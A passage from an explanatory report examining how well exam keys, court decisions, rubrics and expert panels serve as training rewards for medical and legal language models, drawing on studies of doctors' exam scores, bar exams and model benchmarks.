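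The four-option version is much easier. Its wrong options are three combinations drawn at random from the other 31. A model that can reliably judge two of the five statements, but can only guess at the other three, can rule out 24 of those 31 combinations. If it guesses among the remaining options, it will score about 70% with four options but only 12.5% with 32. A model can therefore score near 70% with less than half of the relevant legal knowledge. As in medicine, eliminating options uses real knowledge, but a lawyer who has to advise on all five points can't rely on elimination.

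Open answers are harder to grade consistently. Three legal experts independently marked 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and their marks differed by an average of 1.95 points. When an automated grader was compared with each expert in turn, its mark was closer to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. But models and people differed most on answers where the experts also disagreed with each other, so the grader is least dependable on borderline answers, and a strong average result can hide this.

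LegalBench, which Neel Guha and colleagues released in 2023 with help from many legal professionals, tests legal reasoning outside exams. It has 162 mostly small tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. The tasks cover a wider range of skills than a bar exam, but most still have short answers that a program can check against an answer key. A model could do well on the separate tasks without being able to identify which of them a client's problem requires.

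PRBench, which the data company Scale AI published in November 2025, comes closer to legal advice. Lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 open-ended tasks based on their own work, along with detailed rubrics for grading the answers. On the harder legal tasks, the best model at the time scored about 37%. This score measures how much of a demanding rubric the answers covered, so it isn't comparable to 37% on an exam. Newer models may do better.

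### Where the legal evidence is thinner

The legal studies described here lack two checks that medical researchers have made. Google had doctors review the answer key for MedQA, but none of the legal studies had practising lawyers review theirs, so they give no estimate of how often lawyers would reject the key's answers. They also didn't test the same model on a set of legal questions with and without the answer options.

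The training studies are also weaker. Unilaw-R1 and LegalΔ show that rewards can raise scores on Chinese legal tests, but neither model was tested on open legal advice using a rubric. The results from bar exams, LEXam and PRBench come from other models and mostly other legal systems. Combining these results would require assuming that training on Chinese exam keys affects advice in the same way as training on American or Swiss ones. A fairly simple direct test would be to have lawyers blindly grade open answers from Unilaw-R1 and the model it started from.

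### Court decisions as answer keys

Developers can also train models on court decisions, as Dai and colleagues did in part of their work with the Chinese criminal cases, which record the charges, the applicable legal provisions and the prison terms. The larger model's accuracy in predicting prison terms rose from 42.6% to 67.1%, its biggest gain on any task. Training it to imitate worked solutions without rewards raised accuracy only to 45.1%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the rewards.

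A more accurate prediction of a court's decision isn't necessarily a better judgment. If courts punish some groups more harshly for the same crime, a model gets more reward by copying that bias. Judges also write up the facts of a case after deciding it, and the facts they choose to include can reveal the result. A lawyer meeting a new client has no such summary. Cases that reach a judgment are also unrepresentative, especially in civil law, where most disputes settle.

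Courts also reverse each other. In 1992, a US appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel" under the law on injured seamen, and it later relied on that decision to hold that a dredge was not a vessel either. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dredge ruling in 2005, in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*. Heydari and Leowald use this dispute to show how precedent can settle an open question, but it also shows how an apparently settled answer can change. A model trained on the appeals court's decisions in 2004 would have earned a reward for saying that the dredge was not a vessel, though the same answer and reasoning would have been wrong a year later.

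For some purposes, the court's actual decision is still the right target. A client deciding whether to settle wants to know what the judge is likely to do, even if the judge may be mistaken. Training on past decisions could teach a model to make such forecasts, but those decisions are a poor guide to what a judge ought to decide, or to how a lawyer should argue that existing decisions are wrong.

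### Turning statutes into code

Heydari and Leowald propose rewarding a language model for translating legal rules into a formal programming language. A separate program would check the translation, much as Lean checks a mathematical proof, without relying on exam keys or past outcomes. Their language extends Catala, a language for writing statutes as code. A translation would get full marks if it was well formed and passed a set of tests, partial credit if it was well formed but failed some tests, and nothing otherwise.

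The method suits rules like those for deadlines in German law. Suppose a one-month period starts with an event on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. Once the rules are in code, a program can check such calculations for every possible date. Catala has already helped find an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

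The approach can also expose some disagreements that an exam writer would edit out. If two exceptions to a rule apply at once and give different results, Catala reports a conflict. But it detects only conflicts in the structure of the rules. The program can't determine whether a driver behaved "reasonably" or whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

For vaguer legal tests, the program would check only the form of the argument. One such test is whether a US federal law regulates an activity that substantially affects trade between states. Courts consider several factors, including whether the activity is economic. The program could confirm that the language model had addressed every factor in the right order and that its conclusion followed from its answers. The model would still have to judge whether the activity was economic, and the program could not check that judgment.

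Heydari and Leowald call the checker "a perfect reward signal for training", which goes too far. They acknowledge that if the code contains the wrong rule, the program will confirm a wrong conclusion. Their main protection against this is a set of tests taken from legal commentary and worked examples. Those tests are also answer keys written by experts, and commentators disagree too. In earlier work they cite, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, but that figure measures whether the code was grammatical, not whether it stated the law correctly.

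They have not yet compared their system with ordinary legal AI, so its practical benefits are unknown. It would, however, avoid one fault of exam keys, which accept only one answer even when the law is unsettled. Before the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 on whether Congress could ban people from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether growing it was an economic activity. The checker could have accepted a complete, well-ordered argument for either answer.

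## Do exam scores predict good practice, in people or in models?

Several large studies have found that hospital patients in the United States are slightly less likely to die if their doctor scored well on licensing and certification exams. This is the best evidence that these exams measure something that matters to patients. The evidence that bar exam scores predict good legal practice is weaker, and hardly anyone has tested whether language models' exam scores predict how well they perform in practice. The results for doctors don't automatically apply to models, because every doctor in those studies had also spent years treating patients under supervision.

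### Two ways a test can fall short

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to it. A test may leave out part of the ability (construct underrepresentation), or it may reward something other than the ability (construct-irrelevant variance).

Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, point out that a two-day written bar exam can't test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate. They also argue that the exam favours people who can afford a commercial course and eight to ten weeks of full-time study. Part of that study goes to learning how to take the exam rather than learning law.

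Medical exams don't test whether a model can find the facts, and they can reward it for using clues in the answer options.

The validity of an exam score also depends on how the score is used. A pass can be good evidence that a new doctor knows enough to begin supervised work, but poor evidence that a chatbot can safely advise patients on its own.

### Doctors' scores and their patients' survival

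John Norcini and colleagues studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. All 2,525 doctors in charge had attended medical school abroad and taken Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014) reports that each extra point on the exam was associated with 0.2% fewer deaths, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

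Norcini and other colleagues later ran a larger study of five conditions that included graduates of US medical schools. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data, this time separating differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They found that patients had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital if their doctor's combined score on the three parts of the exam was one standard deviation higher. About 2.7% of the patients died, so this amounts to between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

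The strongest case for exams comes from Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who care for inpatients) and compared those working at the same hospital. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam had an 8.0% lower death rate in the first seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter.

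Gray and colleagues also had the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. The ratings predicted none of the outcomes that the team measured, even though the supervisors had watched the doctors work and their ratings ought to reflect skills that an exam misses. The seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher for patients of doctors with high overall ratings than for patients of those with low ones. The confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so a small benefit is still possible.

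Supervisors may be reluctant to give low ratings, and different hospitals may apply different standards. On an exam, everyone answers many questions, and all the answers are marked the same way. Replacing exams with expert ratings would therefore make assessment more realistic, but not always more informative.

A more recent study looked at doctors already in practice, using a knowledge test they take in instalments to keep their certification. *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025), a summary from ABIM, the board that owns the test, reports nearly the same result as the study of new hospitalists.

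| Study | Doctors | Comparison | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* | 2,525 graduates of foreign schools | One standard deviation on Step 2 CK | 4% lower risk in hospital |
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 in Pennsylvania | One standard deviation on the whole licensing exam | 6% lower odds in hospital |
| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 new hospitalists | Top and bottom quarters on the certification exam | 8.0% lower within seven days |
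| ABIM | More than 4,000 internists | Top and bottom quarters on the continuing test | 8% lower within seven days |

The effects in the last two rows look larger than those in the first two mainly because those rows compare doctors whose scores are further apart. If scores are normally distributed, the mean scores of the top and bottom quarters are about two and a half standard deviations apart, so an 8% difference between those quarters is about 3% per standard deviation.

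In the study by Gray and colleagues, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the 8% difference is about three deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. By 30 days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%, but more patients had died, so the gap was still about three per 1,000. A hospital could save a meaningful number of lives if its lowest-scoring quarter of doctors treated patients as well as its highest-scoring quarter, but a patient choosing between two doctors would learn little from their scores.

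### What else could explain the link?

Comparing doctors within one hospital mostly rules out the possibility that high scorers' patients do better because those doctors work in better hospitals. Differences between the doctors themselves are harder to rule out. Someone who prepares thoroughly for an exam may also read a patient's notes more carefully, and may have trained under better teachers. High scores would then still be a sign of a good doctor, but knowledge might not be the only reason, or even the main one, that the doctor's patients do better.

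Researchers can't settle this by randomly assigning doctors to know more or less medicine. Abulela and colleagues note that their data left out several factors, such as the number of staff per patient and whether specialists were available. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* objects more broadly that many people share the care of a hospital patient, so crediting the outcome to one doctor's score is too simple. In the Pennsylvania data, differences between hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between doctors accounted for about 5%, of which exam scores could explain only part.

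A different problem makes the link look weaker than it is. People who fail the licensing exam can't practise, so the studies include only those who passed, and their scores are closer together than those of everyone who took it. If $r$ is the correlation between score and quality of care among all candidates, and $u$ is the spread of scores among those who passed divided by the spread among everyone, the correlation among those who passed is

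$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If the true correlation between exam scores and quality of care were 0.30, and the scores of people who passed had half the spread of all scores, researchers would see a correlation of only about 0.16. This formula assumes a straight-line relationship. If care gets much worse below the passing score, the studies would miss more of the exam's value than the formula suggests, because nobody observes how people who failed would have treated patients.

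The outcomes also reflect clear-cut medicine more than contested decisions. The Pennsylvania data covered heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and chronic lung disease, and there is detailed guidance on much of their treatment. Research on routine care has the same emphasis. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of three recommended diabetes checks, including an eye exam, which hardly anyone disputes is necessary. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on a recertification exam were 17% more likely to get all three checks.

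Good judgment can raise the death rate among a doctor's patients. If an 83-year-old with failing kidneys refuses dialysis and her doctor respects that, she will probably die sooner than if he had talked her into it. The studies adjust for age and illness, but not for what each patient wanted. They show that the exams test knowledge that helps patients survive, but not whether higher scorers make better decisions when survival isn't the only thing that matters.

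### Bar scores, discipline and effectiveness

Researchers have mostly studied professional discipline among lawyers, because law has no outcome measure equivalent to a hospital death rate. Winning a case depends heavily on the facts and the opponent.

Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California from 1975 to 2016. They found that lawyers with lower bar exam performance were more likely to be disciplined or lose their licence. But they didn't have the lawyers' actual scores and estimated them from proxies, so the pattern may partly reflect whatever else the proxies measure. They describe their measures as having "only modest predictive power" and do not claim that low scores cause misconduct.

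*Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) seems to contradict them. It compares passing scores in up to 48 US jurisdictions with disciplinary records from 2013 to 2018, and finds no relationship between a higher passing score and fewer complaints, charges or sanctions.

Both results could be right. Jurisdictions discipline lawyers at very different rates, which could easily hide a small effect of the passing score. In 2019, Alabama and Iowa publicly disciplined about one lawyer in 100, roughly ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island. Discipline also tends to come late. Anderson and Muller found almost none in California lawyers' first ten years, so most of the lawyers disciplined between 2013 and 2018 had probably taken the exam long before.

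Disciplinary records are a poor measure of legal skill. Only about 2.7% of the Californian lawyers had a public one. Lawyers are disciplined for things like taking clients' money or ignoring their calls, and many who give bad advice are never disciplined.

A study in Nevada measured the quality of new lawyers' work more directly. Researchers obtained the bar exam results of 524 recently admitted lawyers and asked supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate their work. According to Nevada Lawyer (2023), the magazine of the state bar, scores on the multiple-choice part had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. Scores on the written parts, which can't be marked with an answer key, predicted the ratings no better overall, but they had a modest correlation with the judges' ratings.

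This is weaker evidence against the bar exam than it may appear. Everyone in the study had been admitted to practise, which narrows the range of scores. Only 37% of the lawyers approached took part, and they named their own raters, presumably people who thought well of them. The ratings may also have the same faults as the supervisors' ratings in medicine, which didn't predict patients' outcomes, although exam scores did. The Nevada results don't support the idea that a higher multiple-choice score means a better lawyer, but they don't show that the exam is useless either.

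In May 2025 Nevada's supreme court approved a replacement for the state's bar exam in which candidates will also work with clients under supervision (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*). US doctors already have to do supervised work before they can practise independently.

### A score without the practice

All of the newly trained hospitalists had finished residency, where they examined patients, made mistakes under supervision and learned when to call a senior colleague. The exam tests little of this, and it doesn't need to, because the licensing system checks for it separately. Among people who all have this experience, those who know more medicine seem to do somewhat better, but a language model can get the same score without the experience.

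An invented example shows how much this could matter. Let $K$ be a doctor's knowledge and $S$ the doctor's practical skill, both in standard deviations above the average doctor, and suppose that the quality of care is

$$Q = 0.5K + 0.5S$$

Suppose also that doctors who are one standard deviation above average in knowledge tend to be 0.4 above average in practical skill, because diligent people work at both. A doctor who scores one standard deviation above average then has an expected quality of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A model with the same knowledge, but practical skill two standard deviations below the average doctor's, has a quality of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Anyone who interpreted both scores the same way would expect the model to be better than the average doctor, but it is worse.

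Models have some substitutes for practice. Their training text includes case reports and discussions between doctors, and developers train them on conversations. A model can also practise on simulated patients, as Gemini did in *ResidencyRL*. But an exam score doesn't show how much the model has learned from any of this.

A hospital that prefers high scorers uses existing scores to choose among doctors, but a developer who trains a model on exam rewards changes the model to raise its score. The studies of doctors support using scores to choose. To find out whether raising scores helps patients, researchers would have to raise some doctors' scores by drilling them on exam questions, then see whether their patients did better. Drilling might well help a little, since the questions contain real medicine. But if high scorers' patients do better partly because those doctors are diligent or had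 good teachers, raising scores by drilling would help patients less than the studies suggest.

The best defense of exams is that every practitioner, human or machine, needs the knowledge they sample. A system that doesn't know doxycycline can harm a fetus is dangerous to pregnant patients, even if it communicates kindly. This need for knowledge would also explain why adding exam rewards to rubric rewards helped in the HuatuoGPT-3 experiments.

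This reply works best for low scores. A model that gets half the questions on a licensing exam wrong almost certainly shouldn't advise patients. But the leading models now match the answer key on more than 95% of MedQA questions, so those questions are unlikely to test whatever separates the good medical advisers among them from the bad ones.

### Almost no benchmark has been tested against practice

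*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks for language models. One of its 46 criteria was whether the developers had examined how benchmark scores relate to performance in real clinical work. For 45% of the benchmarks, the developers did not address the question, and for another 53% they discussed it without running an experiment. Only one benchmark (2%) came with even a preliminary test.

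These percentages are slightly uncertain. The paper gives the middle group as 28 benchmarks, but 53% of 56 is about 30. GPT-4o suggested the scores, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and could overrule them. The researchers gave the lower score when the documents were unclear, so they may have missed some work that a benchmark's developers had done. The review stops in July 2025. None of this is likely to change the main finding, because the great majority of benchmarks would still lack a test even if several were misclassified.

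Exam scores may be related to good practice even where the relationship hasn't been tested. But Chen, Yu and colleagues cite work by Ahmed Alaa and colleagues that found a poor correlation between models' benchmark results and their performance in real clinical scenarios. Research on human exams has also often compared one exam with another, which is easier than measuring practice. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, describes several studies that compared medical students' exam results with their results on later licensing exams. Developers make a similar comparison when they support a gain on MedQA with a gain on MMLU-Pro.

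Even a proper correlation across models would be hard to interpret. If researchers tested 30 models, from tiny ones to the best available, on both an exam and real clinical work, the correlation would probably be high, because larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A mathematics test might predict clinical performance nearly as well. Among only the leading models, the correlation would be much lower because their scores cover a narrow range. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.8 across all models would fall to about 0.13 in a group with a tenth of the spread in exam scores.

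A correlation of either kind would help a hospital choose a model, but it wouldn't show that training a model on exam answers makes it better with patients. The experiments that compare one model before and after exam training are better evidence on that question, and so far they have shown only slight gains on open tasks.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial of what happens when members of the British public ask a chatbot for medical help. Participants read scenarios that doctors had written and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

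When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models usually named a relevant condition. People using the same models did so much less often, and did no better than the control group. The models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions were also generally much higher than the results people got with the models' help, so a good exam score was a poor guide to whether a model would be useful in a conversation.

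Some users contributed to the failure by leaving out important symptoms or not taking up the model's correct suggestions. Patients do this with doctors too. A good doctor asks about the missing symptoms and checks that the patient has understood, and the exam tests neither skill.

The trial's participants were pretending to be ill, and people with real chest pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions.

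### The beginning of a case

A doctor starts with a patient's complaint and a long list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis, and narrows the list as results come in. Most exam questions begin near the end of this process.

Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models on the whole sequence in a study published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. They used 29 standardised cases, each revealed in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. Rao said the models do well "once the data is complete" but struggle at the open-ended start of a case.

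The contrast fits the idea that exams measure the end of a case better than its beginning, but the 80% figure calls for some caution. Medical students graded the answers using the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference, as an answer key, but good doctors disagree over differentials, as the dermatologists in Google's study of skin conditions did. The figure also depends heavily on how strict the grading was. If an answer had to include all five conditions on a list, and a model included each one 80% of the time independently of the others, it would pass only about a third of the time.

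The researchers also turned off web search and the models' extended reasoning. People who use the current models usually have both, so the failure rate may be lower in practice. The models' training data may also have included the standardised cases, which would inflate the accuracy of their final diagnoses.

Doctors also have to recognise when they don't know. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA, replacing the correct option with a way to decline. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. When the option was "I don't know" instead, it chose it 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", only 20%. In the rest of the cases it picked a wrong answer.

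The team calls the gap between finding a correct answer and declining wrong ones the "humility deficit". It generally grew with model size, so the models that would look best on an ordinary exam tended to have the largest gap. But this is still an altered multiple-choice test, and a model that picks the closest option on a list might be more cautious in a conversation. GPT-5.2 also scored 10 to 13 points lower on the ordinary questions when told to reason step by step, which is odd for such a strong model and suggests that the set-up did not elicit its best performance.

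If the pattern holds outside such tests, exam rewards may contribute to it, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. Medical students also learn to guess on exams, but they then spend years on wards where a wrong guess can hurt someone and calling for help is usually the right thing.

### What a field trial could show

Trials in working clinics come closest to measuring good practice. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on an AI assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during visits. Doctors who later reviewed the records found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant than among those who didn't. This suggests that a model with strong exam scores can be useful when a clinician gathers the facts and makes the final decision.

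It doesn't show that the exam results were the reason, because the assistant ran on a single model. A trial would have to compare models with different scores in the same clinics to find out whether exam scores predict usefulness, and compare one model before and after exam training to find out whether that training helps.

Such a trial would probably have to measure errors or the quality of decisions instead of deaths. Suppose the better model reduced deaths from 3.5% to about 3.2%, a difference as large as the gap between the top and bottom quarters of hospitalists. The researchers would need about 65,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Measuring the quality of decisions would take far fewer patients, but experts would have to judge which decisions were good, and they would disagree on contested cases.

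## Can a reward be built without forcing one answer?

Yes, but most of the alternatives still require someone to make the contested choice at a different step. A language model can compare a free-text answer with a reference, which removes the options but still assumes one correct answer. Rubrics and simulated patients allow credit for more than the conclusion, though someone has to write the criteria or put a value on each outcome. A reward based on how a panel of experts voted can favor answers that report their disagreement, but it takes far more expert time.

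### Removing the options but keeping the key

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned exam items into free-response questions to train the model. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They dropped short questions and those that three small models all answered correctly, and GPT-4o removed any whose answer might be ambiguous or not unique. GPT-4o then rewrote the remaining questions without options, which left about 40,000. This filter removes disputed questions before anyone has to answer them, as a bar exam committee does.

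During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference. An answer that matches gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0.1, and a response that skips the reasoning before the answer gets 0. The 0.1 therefore rewards the model for reasoning before it answers, even if the reasoning is poor.

When the team checked 200 verdicts by hand, GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second. A program that searched for the exact wording of the reference answer was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the reference answers were right.

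One converted question describes a 51-year-old man with a weak, enlarged heart and an irregular heartbeat. The reference answer for the cause is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a lasting fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. Many doctors would write "atrial fibrillation", which is one kind of supraventricular tachycardia and the one his heart tracing suggests. The original options would show a candidate which term the examiners had used. Without them, the reward depends on whether GPT-4o treats the two answers as the same.

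The reinforcement stage raised the 8B model's MedQA score from 69.0% to 72.6%. That is still below the score of AlphaMed, which trained on option letters, so removing the options brought no visible advantage on exams. The team tested the model only on questions with fixed answers, which would not have shown any advantage in free response. Nemotron-CrossThink, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, made similar conversions and covered many subjects besides medicine.

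Grading against a reference also takes some judgment. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded models' answers to flashcards that German medical students use. The physicians could see the reference answer, but the average agreement between two of them was only 0.612 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Flashcards mostly ask for single facts, so the physicians probably disagreed more about how complete or exact an answer had to be than about medicine.

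The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did (0.694 compared with 0.709). But four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more favourably than graders from other model families did. Physicians declined to judge more often on questions they found harder, while seven of the nine models declined in at most 0.51% of cases. When a model's grades are used as rewards in training, a verdict that a physician would have withheld is treated the same as any other.

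### Partial credit from a panel

Medical educators have long used the script concordance test, which is designed to allow for disagreement among experts. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency room cases, describes the format. The candidate reads a scenario, a hypothesis and a new piece of evidence, then rates how the evidence should change a clinician's belief in the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

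A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions as the candidates. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in a breathless woman's lungs, then learns that she took a long flight five weeks ago. Six of ten panel members answer +1, three answer 0 and one answers +2. An answer of +1 then gets full credit, 0 gets half and +2 gets a sixth.

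A minority view therefore earns something, but the most popular answer still earns the most. A model that always answers +1 averages 1.00 on this question, and one that spreads its answers as the panel did averages

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.77$$

Group-relative training on this credit would penalize the 0 answer less than training on an answer key would, but the model would still end up answering +1 every time.

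### Rewarding an honest split

To get a model to report the disagreement, developers have to ask for a probability for each option instead of a single choice, and score those probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, which MedXpertQA used to pick hard questions, and the logarithmic score are both proper.

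Suppose a share $p_i$ of the panel chose option $i$, and the model gives that option probability $q_i$. To score the model, draw one panel member at random and compare the model's probabilities with that person's answer. Leaving out the division by the number of options, the expected Brier score is

$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2 + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

A lower score is better. The model can't affect the second sum, and the first is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the panel's shares. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the drawn person's answer. Higher is better for this score, and its expected value, $\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, is also highest when the model's probabilities equal the panel's shares.

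The table shows four possible reports for a panel that split 60/30/10.

| Model's report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.54 | −0.90 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | −1.10 |
| 90/5/5 | 0.70 | −1.26 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Complete certainty gets the worst result on both scores, and its log score is infinitely bad because 40% of the panel chose answers to which the model gave zero probability. Even equal thirds, the split for a model with no information about the answer, scores better than 90/5/5.

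This result depends on the panel as much as on the formula. If the Brier score uses an exam key instead, the "drawn expert" always answers A, so the best report is 100% A. A model that can't predict the key with certainty might still report 60/30/10, but those numbers would be its probabilities for which answer the examiners chose, not estimates of how many doctors would choose each one.

The panel also has to be fairly large. If 60% of all specialists favour A, 30% B and 10% C, three specialists picked at random will all agree about 24% of the time, and the question will look settled. *ER-Reason* still relied on three emergency physicians, because the work required specialists and was time-consuming.

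In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, six language models served as the expert panel for a 32-item script concordance test for medical students. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* gives a reason to be wary of using models this way. Twenty-four pathology experts had agreed on 141 of 180 questions. When researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 five times each, each model's repeated answers matched more often than the experts' answers had. At its least random setting, GPT-4 answered consistently on all 39 questions that had divided the experts.

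These models are old, but a newer one would have the same problem, because asking one model five times measures its consistency and not the range of professional opinion. Answers from different developers' models might vary more, though those models were trained on much of the same text.

Some specialist panels already record their votes. The St. Gallen panel, an international group of breast cancer experts, votes on treatment questions where the evidence leaves room for doubt. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared several models with the panel's 2025 votes. The models' first choice matched the panel's on 54% to 64% of questions. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the researchers also allowed a second choice and left out questions with only two options. Part of that rise is automatic, since two random picks from three options include the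 panel's favourite two times in three. Votes like these could supply training rewards at little extra cost, but only for the few questions such panels consider.

### How models do on script concordance tests

In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues collected 750 script concordance questions from ten sets of medical tests and compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, with 63.6%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

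The published version covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%, DeepSeek-R1 at 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1%. These scores average partial credit, so 67.8% doesn't mean o3 got a third of the questions wrong. In the example of the breathless woman, a panel member picked at random would average only 77%.

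The models chose the ends of the scale too often and often failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. Models that reason at length were especially likely to give extreme answers. That would fit with training on questions that have one right answer, since such training never rewards a model for answering "slightly more likely". But o3 also reasons at length and had the best score, and the developers trained these models in many other ways.

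The scale may exaggerate the models' overconfidence. If panel members tend to avoid −2 and +2, a candidate who reasons as they do but gives more extreme ratings will lose credit, while one who stays near the middle will gain credit without knowing more medicine. Warner and colleagues have since added the public part of this test to their Medmarks suite. Models released since 2025 may well do better.

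### When most of the panel is wrong

A panel score can reward an answer that is popular but wrong. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate. A panel from 1985 would probably have given full credit for prescribing them and little for withholding them.

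Panels can go wrong in law for the simpler reason that rules differ by state. If a national panel considered the injured client in Virginia, most members might vote for the rule in their own states, and a model trained on those votes would learn to report the wrong rule as the majority view.

An exam key from 1985 would have had the same fault as the cardiologists' panel, though the panel's votes would at least record any doubters. The objection is stronger when the minority are mistaken, because their wrong answer then earns partial credit that a correct key would not give. Vote shares can't distinguish defensible disagreement from gaps in knowledge, a problem Google's check of MedQA also had.

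Panel scores therefore suit questions on which experts still disagree after seeing the evidence and each other's reasons. For a question such as whether doxycycline is safe in pregnancy, looking up the answer is better than counting the experts' votes.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric score, computed as on HealthBench, can take the place of the ones and zeros in group-relative training.

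Suppose an elderly man who takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes keeps falling, and his daughter asks whether he should stop taking it. A rubric might give 6 points for explaining the risk of stroke without the drug, 6 for explaining the risk of bleeding after a fall, 4 for asking how he falls, and 8 for recommending that he continue the drug. The table compares three replies.

| Reply | Rubric score | Score if the key is "continue" |
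|---|---|---|
| Covers both risks, asks about the falls, recommends continuing | 24/24 = 100% | 1 |
| Covers both risks, asks about the falls, recommends stopping | 16/24 = 67% | 0 |
| Mentions only stroke, recommends continuing | 14/24 = 58% | 1 |

Unlike the answer key, the rubric ranks the careful reply that recommends stopping above the careless one that recommends continuing. But once training has made all the replies careful, their scores differ only by the 8 points for continuing, and the rubric pushes the model towards that recommendation just as a key would.

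A doctor who reviewed such a rubric one criterion at a time might accept all four without noticing that the last one settles a disputed question. The rubric's writer could avoid this by giving the 8 points for any recommendation that takes account of the man's own priorities. *ConRub-Med* kept only criteria that three language models all supported, a method that would tend to drop disputed criteria. That keeps the rubric from favoring one answer, but it may also leave no reward for explaining the dispute.

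Physicians also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. OpenAI compared HealthBench's model grader with physicians who had judged the same replies, and the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. That makes the grader a fair substitute for a single physician, but a single physician's verdict on a borderline reply depends partly on which physician is asked.

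### Defective criteria

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) looked for faults in the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark based on clinicians' own chats with models. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as aimed at the wrong thing or too rigid, and 29.6% as combining several requirements into one.

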